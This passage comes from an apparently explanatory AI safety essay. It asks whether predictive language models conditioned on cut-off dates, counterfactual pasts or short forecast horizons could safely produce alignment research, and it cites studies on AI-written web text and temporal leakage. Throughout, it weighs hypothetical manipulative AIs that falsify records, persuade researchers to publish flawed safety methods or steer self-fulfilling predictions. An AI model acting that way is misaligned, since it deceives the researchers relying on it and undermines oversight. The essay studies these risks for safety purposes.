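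Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* also used Common Crawl, with 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. About 10% of the pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web (2026). A likely reason this is so much lower than Visokay and colleagues' 24% is that Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that detectors miss. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Language doesn't explain the gap, because they found more AI text on English pages than on others.

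Both figures include old pages, so they understate how much new writing comes from AI. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages in the July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew could read a date on only 10% to 15% of pages, though, and those may not be typical. The Decoder's *researchers find ai text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study that used a different method and got a similar result. It took monthly samples from the Internet Archive and found that AI had written all or part of about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025.

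Training only on well-known sites would not keep AI text out. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other important sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times. The researchers also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%.

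### Where should the cut-off fall?

A cut-off at the end of 2021 is early enough to keep AI text out of the training data, and it would still leave a great deal to learn from. FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages that many developers train on, contains 15 trillion English tokens (words or pieces of words) from crawls between 2013 and 2025, and most of that period came before ChatGPT. The cut-off is also fairly easy to enforce, because a page archived in 2021 cannot contain text written in 2023.

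A cut-off before summer 2022 would also exclude the forum posts in which researchers first described these strategies. The model would then be less likely to predict that a manipulative AI would prepare for them, though it might still predict this without having seen the posts.

However, text from 2021 contains plenty about AI. A model trained on it might assign some probability to a laboratory having a powerful system in secret, and could readily forecast that one would appear within a few years. In the "AI writer" transcript, GPT-3.5 named an AI as the author at a time when AI had written almost none of the web, so removing AI-written text does not stop a model from predicting AI authors. To prevent such predictions, a developer would need a cut-off from before people wrote much about such systems, which could mean going back several decades.

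The cutoff date also affects what the model can usefully work on. If the user wants research on the safety of modern language models, a model trained on text up to 2021 has to predict how people would study systems that are absent from its training text, and one trained on text up to 1930 would first have to predict the invention of the computer.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers build datasets now that are large and rich enough to train useful models well into the future. Their paper appeared in January 2023, just before the share of AI text began to climb. Datasets of text from before then become harder to replace each year.

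### How capable are models trained on old text?

In 2022 Jermyn worried that moving the cut-off to before the internet would probably leave too little text to train a useful model. Several groups have since trained models with cut-offs that early, mostly to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight.

The largest such model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. A third project, Ranke-4B, used 80 billion tokens to train models of 4 billion parameters with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Other languages may offer much less text.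 *Wieszcz-XIX* describes a Polish collection from before 1918 that has 3.1 billion words.

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern counterpart to talkie on FineWeb. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the two models have the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation. The model trained on old text did worse on standard tests on average. Many of the questions would have made no sense to anyone in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie was weaker on knowledge.

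This comparison isolates the effect of the text itself, because everything else is equal. It leaves out a second disadvantage of the cut-off, which is that the developer of talkie would soon run out of text, while a developer with no cut-off could go on to train the modern twin on many times more.

Results from Luo and colleagues, who tested several models on the same questions, show this larger gap more clearly. ARC is a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks which of four endings best continues a short description. Guessing would score about 25% on each. GPT-2 XL is an OpenAI model from 2019, and Qwen3-4B is a modern model from Alibaba.

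| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

On HellaSwag, talkie scores about the same as a 2019 model an eighth of its size. Part of its shortfall against modern models comes from the language of the questions. Luo and colleagues selected HellaSwag items about timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern AI rewrite them in the prose of around 1800. Qwen3-4B scored 66.2% on the timeless items in modern English and 54.0% on the rewritten ones, while talkie scored 51.2% and 52.3%. The modern model's lead therefore shrank from 15 points to less than 2. The usual scores understate the old-text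 model's common sense, but they are the better guide to how well it would help with a modern problem, because a user would describe that problem in modern language.

Tests of new skills are less encouraging. Levine and colleagues showed old-text models a few short programs in Python, a programming language created long after 1930, and asked them to write new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the old-text models solved far fewer problems than modern models did, although larger old-text models did slightly better. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that shifts each letter of a message forwards, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to make a function that shifts them back.

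Models trained only on old text also predict later history poorly. Levine and colleagues measured how probable talkie rated descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, and the descriptions became less probable for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s. Using talkie to predict a document from the 2020s would mean relying on it for decades that it forecasts badly.

Some of the lost ability can be recovered. Most old text exists only on paper, and programs that convert scanned pages to text make many errors. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such conversions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning of the converted text raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable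 as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

If they are right, Jermyn was too pessimistic about training a useful model on pre-internet text. But the estimate still falls well short of what these strategies need. Nobody would expect the original ChatGPT to predict ten years of expert research accurately, and a trillion tokens is only about a fifteenth of FineWeb.

A model loses less ability when its cut-off is more recent. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of FineWeb in date order, and saved a copy at the end of each year's text from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 copy averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and language. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size with no date restriction, averaged 69.2%. The difference was about one point on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 27 points on the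 easy ARC questions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text sacrifices very little performance, and that most of the gap comes from the scale of training. The test scores are weak support for this, because the copy they tested was also trained on recent text, up to the end of 2024, and differs from Gemma in much more than dates. Their financial test is better evidence. They used each year's copy to build stock portfolios from the following year's news, and compared the results with portfolios from the final copy, which was trained on all the text. The earlier copies' returns for a given amount of risk were close to the final copy's, though judging whether news is good for a share price is a much narrower task than research.

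### How does later text get in?

All of these projects try to exclude text from after the cut-off, and the two largest have not fully succeeded. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed. The released model still contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues filtered the documents with a program that searches for wording from later periods, but misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can still get through.

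Luo and colleagues traced the source of two leaked answers from TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the other about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The text came from a library collection that gives each item a main date. For a book, this is the year of printing, but for a journal it can be the year the journal began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore enter the training data because the journal's first issue appeared before 1913.

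Tests have found few leaks. Luo and colleagues questioned several historical models about 1,744 events and found that none could describe more than 0.9% of the events after its cut-off. But the models also did poorly on events before it. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and a correct description for only 6.2% of those earlier events, and the chat version of talkie did so for 34.5%. Tests like this may miss leaks in a model that recalls little of its training text.

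Other checks are just as hard to interpret. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar and Gangadharan (2026) gave models a date and asked about economic growth at that time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, models that could not have known the answers scored up to 0.64 because they had general expectations about particular dates and periods. An above-chance score therefore doesn't prove a leak. They also found that tests meant to detect whether a particular document was in a model's training data mostly sorted documents by period and type.

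A stray report about the United Nations does no harm by itself and would matter less than a leaked article about computers, but it is evidence that the model's records continue after 1930. Training on it could therefore lead the model to assign more probability to later dates, and later kinds of author, for any document it predicts.

Modern AI can also influence the model through the tools that developers use. Levine and colleagues found that newer AI systems transcribed scanned pages more accurately than older programs, but tended to insert modern facts into the text. Turning the base model into a chat assistant added more modern influence. They first trained it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but later had one Claude model grade talkie's answers and another hold conversations with it for further training. After the grading stage, the smaller version of talkie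 wrote in the style of modern list articles.

Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach, allowing each answer in their training examples to use only words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A modern AI still wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then reviewed. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) instead discards any document published after the cut-off in both stages of training. A developer who only needs a predictor can avoid this problem by leaving the base model as it is.

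### Could developers keep recent text and filter out AI?

Since early cut-offs discard so much useful text, Hubinger and colleagues also consider keeping recent documents and removing only the AI-written ones. The training data would then mention AI constantly but contain none of its output. The model might learn that its camera does not record AI text, and so never predict any, even for a world full of AI systems.

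Their first objection is that the filter has to be nearly perfect. If some AI text gets through, the rule "never predict AI text" no longer fits the training data, and the model is unlikely to learn it. Current detectors fall far short of this standard. When Pew compared two detectors from the same company, they agreed on 96% of pages, but they would often agree by chance because most pages are human-written. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.61. Detectors can do much worse outside English. One that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of the AI text in other languages.

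Suppose 240 of 1,000 web pages contain AI text, as in August 2026, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the others. It leaves 12 pages with AI text and about 752 without, so the share of pages with AI text falls from 24% to 1.6%. A predictor trained on the filtered pages should assign a lower probability to an AI author. But the 12 AI pages that remain are the ones that look most like human writing. The model could learn that its camera records AI text only when the text passes for human, and text from a manipulative AI would probably pass.

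The developer also has to decide what counts as AI text. Pew's detector gives each page a score from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI, and Pew counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. Many pages fall in between because a person wrote a draft and an AI revised it. A strict filter would remove much of the recent human writing that the developer wanted to keep.

Even with a perfect filter, nobody knows how to control what the model learns from the filtered data. It might learn that AI text never enters its records, as intended, or only that the records exclude whatever this particular filter detects. Both lessons fit all the training data, but they could lead to different predictions about the first document from a more advanced AI.

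Hubinger and colleagues' last objection, which they think may be fatal, is that a manipulative AI can get its ideas into the records by persuading people to write them. For example, it might suggest a flawed safety method to a researcher, who finds it convincing and writes the paper without further help. The filter would correctly classify the paper as human work and keep it. A model trained on such papers could predict more of them, and its users would read the AI's ideas in a person's words. An early cut-off keeps this influence out of the training data, because no such AI existed when the text was written.

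## Can a model that knows later history be made to predict an earlier one?

A developer can train a model on all available text, including recent text, and then ask it about an earlier date. The user might tell the model that the year is 2000, or supply records of a history in which nobody went on to build powerful AI. This is far cheaper than training a new model on old text, because it works with any existing model. However, the model has learned what really happened after 2000, and the user needs predictions that don't depend on that knowledge.

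### Why ask about a past that never happened?

Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach very promising if the model generalises well. Unlike a strict training cut-off, it lets the user start from any year, add records that make AI unlikely, and continue the history for centuries. Starting early still lowers the baseline probability of AI. Recent training text also gives the model good evidence that the year 2000 is over, so it has less reason to treat its answer as a forecast that could fulfil itself.

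"Patient Research", the prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models*, shows how much a user might specify. Besides the ban and the chip controls, it describes a world where any software that performs optimisation is inspected as strictly as aircraft software, and computers run only approved programs. People sometimes break the ban, but none of their systems reaches human-level ability in any field on a set list. Later generations check the textbook with proof-checking machines built under strict supervision, and researchers who didn't work on the book also read it themselves. Jermyn included this much detail because he didn't know how to describe a more probable world that had solved the problem.

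He saw that two thousand years of research might not be enough. The most probable worlds that fit the prompt could then be ones where somebody had built an AI anyway, or where the researchers wrongly believed they had succeeded. He proposed varying the dates, budgets and restrictions, sampling a textbook from each version, and comparing the results. Users could also run the proofs through checkers they built themselves. These checks should catch obvious mistakes, but a manipulative AI might appear in several versions and plant the same flaw in each.

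One commenter doubted that a language model would simulate the two thousand years. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a language model might likewise produce a textbook without working through the research behind it. Jermyn himself wrote that a lot depends on the model staying accurate whatever the user conditions on.

### What would a model make of a war that never happened?

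Hubinger and colleagues imagine giving a model trained on text up to 2022 the condition that a nuclear war broke out in 2020. The user wants to know

P(document | text up to 2019, report of the war)

but the model has learned from later text as well, so its prediction is closer to

P(document | text up to 2022, report of the war)

The model therefore has to find a world that could have produced both the report and two more years of ordinary newspapers.

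The model might treat the prompt as a question about a counterfactual past, as intended. It might instead treat the report as fiction, or as evidence that a deceptive superintelligence has manipulated the past. Hubinger and colleagues don't know which interpretation a model would use, and they consider the approach fairly dangerous unless developers understand what the model is doing.

Suppose the model puts the chance that a given document is an invented news report of such a war at one in a million, and the chance that it is a true report, with two years of ordinary newspapers still to follow, at one in a trillion. By Bayes' rule, a document that reports the war is then a million times more likely to be fiction. A user who asked for safety research from that world would get the kind of research a novelist might make up.

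The usual way to stop a model from treating a condition as fiction is to add evidence that it is real. To show that an alignment textbook is not a joke, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding technical reviews, news coverage, signed statements from researchers, and sightings of the book on several days other than 1 April. This works if all the evidence could have arisen naturally. When the condition contradicts the training data, the added evidence may instead favour an AI that can falsify records, because each addition may lower the probability of a natural origin more than it lowers the probability that an AI faked everything.

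Jermyn also worried that a model might still predict the developments a user meant to prevent, even if it treats the past as counterfactual. Suppose the user supplies records of events that should have prevented the industrial revolution. Aeroplanes appear so often in the training data that the model might predict some other route to industry, and aeroplanes would still turn up in the later documents. The model would then be predicting from a narrow and improbable set of histories, with consequences that are hard to foresee. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suspect that the training data might limit users to very minor changes in the past.

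### Can a prompt make a model set aside what it knows?

Researchers would like to test forecasting models on past events, which only works if a model can ignore the answers it has already learned. They have therefore tested whether models can do this. A *prompted cut-off* is an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing about events after a given date.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with three sets of questions. The first has 675 questions about facts that changed, such as who is president of the United States. The second asks for the meanings of 303 words at a given cut-off date. With a cut-off around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The third has 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. For example, a model with a cut-off of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo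 Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cut-off.

Three chat models succeeded on about 82.5% of the first set, 70.0% of the second and only 19.2% of the third. The questions in the first and third sets offered two answers, one for each cut-off, so a model that guessed would have scored about 50%. On the third set, the models mostly answered from the history they had learned. The researchers also compared two of these, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, with two models trained to reason at length before answering. Each range below covers two wordings of the instruction.

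| Model | Facts asked for directly | Word meanings | Later events that only influence the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 57–58% | 13–15% |
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 69–75% | 14–20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84–85% | 67% | 70–72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89–90% | 57–62% | 48–53% |

The reasoning models did much better on the third set, although o3 still got about half of it wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest that models fail partly because much of their training text is undated, and partly because nobody has fine-tuned them on instructions of this kind.

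Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that two additions to the prompt help. One has the model state its cut-off in a short sentence before it answers. The other has it first recall a relevant fact from before the cut-off, and its year. On questions like the Olympics one, GPT-4o chose the correct earlier answer about 51% of the time with the plain instruction and 66% with both additions. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events.

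These rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. Given the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of such questions in Asai and colleagues' test and 14% in Gao and colleagues' test. Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that all their models could answer without a cut-off, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference. The comparisons between prompts within each study are more reliable than the rates.

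Asai and colleagues also took 900 events from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly. They set the cut-off between zero and nine years before each event and asked the model whether an event of that name had ever occurred. It correctly answered no 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both additions. These scores may overstate how well the model ignored later history, because the correct answer was always no and a model that denied everything would have scored 100%.

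### Does hidden knowledge still affect a forecast?

A model can know what came later and still give the right earlier answer. For example, it could answer "2020" for the Olympics by recalling the pandemic and working out what people expected before it. A forecast is a harder test because there is often no obvious earlier answer to imitate.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told every model to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023. They reasoned that if the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

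Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. It worked best for business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst for politics and international affairs, closing only 33%. They suspect that widely reported events are harder for a model to suppress.

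The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations and 98.2% of the other models' did not mention later events. Yet the reasoning models had the larger gap in Brier score, 0.097 against 0.067. Some explanations did show a leak. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, gave a probability of 100% that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession.

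These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were the best at changing their answers. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out what someone unaware of later events would say, but doesn't stop its knowledge of those events from affecting its forecasts.

### How much of the gap is memory?

Some of the gap probably has another cause. Even a forecaster who knew nothing after January 2023 would find questions about 2025 harder than questions about 2023, because 2025 is further away. Li and colleagues used human forecasters to check the difficulty of the questions, and they scored almost the same on both groups (0.232 and 0.243). But those people forecast within two weeks of each question opening, with access to current news.

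Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that models know more about periods close to their training cut-off, so their forecasts get worse further from it even if they have memorised no answers. The researchers scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came at least 30 days after each model's cut-off. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern auditors usually treat as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of such scores is enough to distinguish memorisation from this effect without some outside reference.

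One such reference is a known cut-off. General knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop abruptly where the training data ends. Li and colleagues found sudden jumps in error despite their instruction. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cut-off in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cut-off in January 2025. The quarterly averages they used are coarse, but harder questions alone would not make the two models get worse at different dates.

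Zhang and Stadie used a more careful version of this test and found clear leakage at a cut-off in only one case. Five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious showed no significant leakage at the cut-offs tested. These results don't rule out leakage further back, since news of an event can take time to enter the training data.

They also show that a little memory can improve a score a great deal. Suppose leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the model's honest estimate to the real outcome:

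forecast = (1 − w) × honest estimate + w × outcome

If leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome, the error is multiplied by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². For example, if the forecast without the leak is 40% and the event happened, the score is 0.36. Moving halfway to the outcome gives a forecast of 70% and a score of 0.09, so the score improves by three quarters of the maximum possible amount.

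By the same formula, the 52% of the gap that remained in Li and colleagues' experiment may overstate how much the models still relied on memory. If the models had recalled every outcome perfectly without the instruction, and the whole gap came from memory, a w of about 0.31 would leave 52% of it. The instruction could therefore have removed more than two thirds of memory's effect on the forecasts.

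### How else does later knowledge get in?

A question can reveal its own answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare a tester to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can mark the answer only if alien life has already been found by 2035, so the answer must be yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. "Patient Research" may have a similar weakness, because a worldwide ban on machine learning research in 2000 is an odd thing to ask about unless the writer knows how important the field became.

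Collecting genuine old documents with a modern search engine can also let in later knowledge, because later events may have influenced which documents it returns. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results featured American electoral procedure, a connection that people made only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

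A model's own account of what it knows is also unreliable. GPT-4o normally said that its knowledge ended in October 2023 and that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ended in November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that prompting a model to ignore what it knows from after a cut-off date fails because models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. It proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and basing the answer only on the claims that pass. The method would be hard to apply to a counterfactual past, because no archive can confirm what happened after the histories diverge. It might also miss knowledge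 that affects a forecast without appearing in any claim.

Another check is to change the date in the prompt and see whether the forecast changes. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) applies this check to economic forecasts and warns that an unchanged forecast proves little, because the model might use later data under both dates.

### Can models work out what would have happened?

Models can do this well when nothing they have memorised interferes. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small networks on sequences of number pairs that followed the rule y = βx + u, where β is a slope and u is random noise. At the end of each sequence, the network had to predict what y would have been in one specified pair if x had been different. For example, if the slope is 3 and the pair is x = 2, y = 7, the noise must be 1, so y would have been 13 if x had been 4.

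To answer, the network has to estimate the slope from the other pairs, recover the noise in this pair, and apply it to the new case. A 12-layer network of the GPT-2 design came close to the best possible accuracy once it had seen enough examples. Older designs could also do the task, but with larger errors. Miller and colleagues report similar results for quantities that influence each other over time, and treat these as preliminary evidence that models could write counterfactual stories.

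Predicting from a counterfactual past requires the same steps. The model infers the hidden state of the world in 2000, changes one thing, and predicts what follows. The change in these experiments is an *intervention*, meaning that the new value of x replaces the old one without altering anything the network infers about what came before. If a model treated the ban in "Patient Research" as an intervention, it would infer nothing about who caused the ban, so the ban would not make a manipulative AI more likely and the problem in the odds calculation would not arise.

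A prompt gives a predictor only a report of a ban, though, and a predictor normally infers what could have led to such a report. Miller and colleagues' networks learned to treat the new x as an intervention because their training included the correct answers, but nobody has the correct answers for a history with a ban on AI. Unlike a model trained on recent text, the networks also had no memory of a real outcome competing with the right answer.

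### Would a model forget that people built AI?

None of these experiments asked a model to ignore the existence of AI, so any conclusion about whether it could is an inference. A model that cannot fully ignore an election result may not be able to ignore the arrival of AI either. Zhang and Stadie's account suggests that AI would be especially hard to ignore, because in their account leakage is greatest for outcomes that surprised forecasters and that the training data covers heavily. The rapid progress of language models fits both descriptions, at least for a forecaster in 2000 or 2015.

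Even weak leakage could matter. Suppose a model with no later knowledge would give a 5% chance that somebody builds advanced AI by 2026 despite a ban. If memory moves that estimate 31% of the way towards what really happened, it rises to about 34%. Moving it only 5% of the way would nearly double it. The user might not notice, because a textbook that never mentions modern AI can still come from a world in which the model predicts that AI exists. The chip controls and inspections in the prompt would then lower the chance of AI much less than they appear to.

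There is some reason to expect base models to do better than the instruction-following models used in the prompting experiments. Much of a base model's training consists of continuing old documents, and a real newspaper from 1995 never mentions what happened in 1996. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for leaving later events out of earlier text. But this training covers only the history that took place, so it should help more with an ordinary document from 1995 than with a textbook from a world that banned AI research in 2000.

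Developers could also change what the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing training data that contradicts the condition, though the model might then learn to predict what the filter lets through instead of what would happen in the altered world. Li and colleagues leave open whether *unlearning*, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, would work better than a prompt. Gao and colleagues suggest trying fine-tuning on cut-off instructions, but this might only make the model's later knowledge harder to detect.

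Soon after writing "Patient Research", Jermyn avoided the problem by dropping counterfactual pasts and assuming that a model could handle only futures consistent with its training data. Every condition then had to concern a date after that data ended. This leaves the user with the higher baseline of the present and far less freedom to design a world without AI.

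## When does a short forecast horizon help?

A user who can set conditions only on the future can keep AI out by asking about a date so close that nobody has time to build a dangerous system first. In 2022 Jermyn suggested asking a model to predict what the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post work on AI safety, would contain five years later. The request involves no war or treaty, so it gives the model no special reason to predict a hidden AI. Jermyn accepted a small chance that a misaligned AI would have written some of the predicted research, and advised anyone who found five years too risky to use a shorter horizon.

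He also suggested two ways to get more out of the same five years. The user could add evidence that researchers had spent more of their time on the problems the user thinks most important, which is a mild condition. The user could also ask for a post, written at the end of the period, in which researchers explain what they wish they had worked on instead. Such a post would warn of dead ends before anyone had spent years exploring them.

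### What does a short horizon leave open?

A short horizon doesn't lower the baseline probability that a manipulative AI is already running when the interval begins. It also does little to keep out ordinary AI text. A forecast made in late 2026 starts from a web where roughly a quarter of pages contain some of it, and a faithful prediction of next month's papers would include papers that people wrote with AI help.

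Predictions can still be self-fulfilling over a short horizon, because people can read them at the start of the period and act on them before it ends. A forecast that one safety method will dominate the Alignment Forum in five years could lead researchers to switch to it. Cutting the horizon to one year gives them less time to react but doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the prediction unread until the year ended would prevent this, but by then people could read the real Forum instead.

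Jermyn noted that people in the predicted future will probably want to consult the model too, so the model has to predict its own later answers. The user could add a condition that nobody consults it, but people are unlikely to ignore a useful tool, and one explanation for their ignoring it is that a hidden AI controls what they do.

### How does the risk grow with the horizon?

Lucassen and Hubinger separate two sources of risk. An improbable condition raises the probability the model gives to an existing AI being behind it, and a long interval gives people time to build an AI. They thought a manipulative AI would very probably appear within a thousand years of predicted history, but ten years might be fine.

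One calculation can include both. Let b be the baseline probability, h the chance that a manipulative AI arises in any one year, and T the horizon in years. The probability that such an AI exists by the end of the interval is

A = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − h)^T

If the AI always meets the user's condition, and the condition has natural probability x, the odds formula gives

risk = A / (A + (1 − A)x)

This example assumes a baseline of 0.1% and a yearly chance of 2%. An ambitious request might be for a full solution to the alignment problem, and a modest one for a sound paper on a narrow question that people are already studying. Both are more likely to come about naturally over a longer horizon. The natural probabilities below are invented.

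| Horizon | Manipulative AI exists by the end | Ambitious request: natural probability | Ambitious request: risk | Modest request: natural probability | Modest request: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1% | 0.1% | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| 5 years | 9.7% | 2% | 84% | 80% | 12% |
| 20 years | 33% | 20% | 71% | 95% | 34% |

A short horizon lowers the risk only for the modest request. For the ambitious one, the shortest horizon is the most dangerous, because people would so rarely succeed within a year that an AI is nearly always the likelier explanation for a success. Between one year and five, the probability that people succeed on their own rises twentyfold, while the probability of a manipulative AI rises less than fivefold, so a longer horizon lowers the risk.

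Extending the horizon further doesn't make the ambitious request safe. If people had a 60% chance of solving the problem within fifty years, the risk at that horizon would be about 74%, slightly higher than at twenty years. The best horizon for this request is somewhere between the two, but even there the model would probably be predicting an AI's work.

By the same formula, a cautious user who tolerates a 5% risk and looks one year ahead can only request things that had at least a 41% chance of happening anyway. At five years, no request stays within the 5% limit, because the risk is 9.7% before the user adds any condition.

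These figures somewhat overstate the danger because they assume that an AI built in the last week of the interval could still produce what the user asked for. If an AI needed six months to do that, only those built in the first half of a one-year interval would count, and the risk for the ambitious request would still be about 92%.

### How far ahead is it reasonable to look?

The 2% yearly chance should be compared with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. These usually give a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the technology is as likely as not to exist. Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2032 implies about 11% a year, and a median of 2050 implies just under 3%.

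Only some advanced systems would be manipulative. If one in five were, the yearly chance would be about 2% on the earlier forecast and 0.6% on the later one. If half were, the figures would be about 5% and 1.4%. The table shows how far ahead a user could look before the risk passes a chosen limit, with the same 0.1% baseline and no other condition.

| Yearly chance of a manipulative AI | Horizon at 1% risk | Horizon at 5% risk |
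|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22 months | 10 years |
| 2% | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 2 months | 1 year |

A condition with a natural probability of 50% roughly halves each of these horizons. Jermyn's five-year horizon would therefore be cautious only for someone who expects advanced AI to arrive late and most of it to be benign. With a yearly chance of 5%, his request for the Forum, which has no such condition, would carry a risk of about 23% over five years.

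The limits on the horizon are tighter when the concern is self-fulfilling prophecies, because Hubinger and colleagues then want the predicted world to contain no powerful AI of any kind. The relevant yearly chance is therefore that of any advanced AI appearing, including benign systems. On the 2032 forecast, a world five years ahead has about a 44% chance of containing advanced AI.

A constant yearly chance is a strong assumption. Lucassen and Hubinger's 2022 post gives an example in which advanced AI is expected in 25 years on average, with a standard deviation of five years. The chance of it arriving is then almost zero in the first five years and only about one in a thousand in the first ten. Someone who is confident that AI is far off can therefore look further ahead than someone with the same average date but much less confidence, although the estimate that matters is the model's own.

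Whether a given risk is too high depends on the chance of success without the prediction. In the same example, the current plan for solving alignment would take 35 years on average, also with a standard deviation of five, so it would have only about an 8% chance of finishing before advanced AI arrived. If predicted research saved ten years, that chance would rise to 50%. A 12% chance that the prediction was manipulated would lower it to 44%, still far better than 8%. This comparison only holds if a safe prediction saves ten years, and a short forecast of modest work might save very little.

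### Can many short runs replace one long one?

If a problem divides into parts, the user can run a separate short forecast for each part and combine the answers. One run might predict a year of work on detecting deception, and another a year of work on a proof that doesn't depend on it. Hubinger and colleagues propose this to recover some of the research lost by keeping the horizon short.

Dividing an ambitious request can help a great deal. Suppose the result with a 0.1% natural probability in one year consists of three independent parts, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. Asking for all three in a single run gives the 96% risk of manipulation from the table. Asking for one part per run gives a risk of about 18% each time, and about 44% that at least one of the three runs is manipulated. That is still dangerous, but the risk is lower because the model has to account for only one unlikely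 success per run.

For likely requests, splitting the work into separate runs can increase the total risk. Lucassen and Hubinger find that, for a plan with two independent steps, a single run is better when the steps are likely to succeed and separate runs are better when they are not. For the modest request, one twenty-year run carries a risk of about 34%, while twenty one-year runs at 4% each carry about a 56% chance that at least one is manipulated. The total is higher because each run has its own condition, which raises the chance of manipulation. Even without conditions, twenty one-year runs carry about the same total risk as one twenty-year run, 35% against 33%.

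Making runs shorter doesn't by itself reduce the risk per year of research, at least when their risks are independent. If each run has probability p of containing a manipulative AI, the user should expect to meet one after about 1/p runs. At 4% that is 25 runs, and the chance of meeting at least one in those 25 is 64%.

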